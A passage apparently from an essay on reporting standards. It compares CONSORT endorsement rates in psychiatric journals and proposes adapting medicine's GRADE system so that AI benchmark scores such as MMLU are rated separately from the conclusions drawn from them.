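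The psychiatric study tests this most directly. After the guideline for abstracts appeared, journals that endorsed CONSORT reached 45.9%, compared with 45.4% for journals that did not, so endorsement made almost no visible difference. Enforcement may still be useful, because endorsement can be a very mild step. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* distinguishes journals that mention CONSORT in their instructions from journals that require a completed checklist. On the four-level scale, a mention is only a request. High-impact general medical journals did much better than the rest in the psychiatric study, averaging 69.0%, but they may also attract better-written papers.

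The medical evidence thus supports part of the explanation, that requests alone achieve modest gains, much as they have for error bars at NeurIPS. It is still an inference that a strict requirement would achieve much more.

GRADE, another tool from medicine that Oh also recommends, comes closer to the problem of construct validity. It rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation based on it. A similar rule for benchmarks would rate a score separately from the conclusion drawn from it. There might then be strong evidence that a model ranks first on MMLU, but weak evidence that it knows more law than a graduate.
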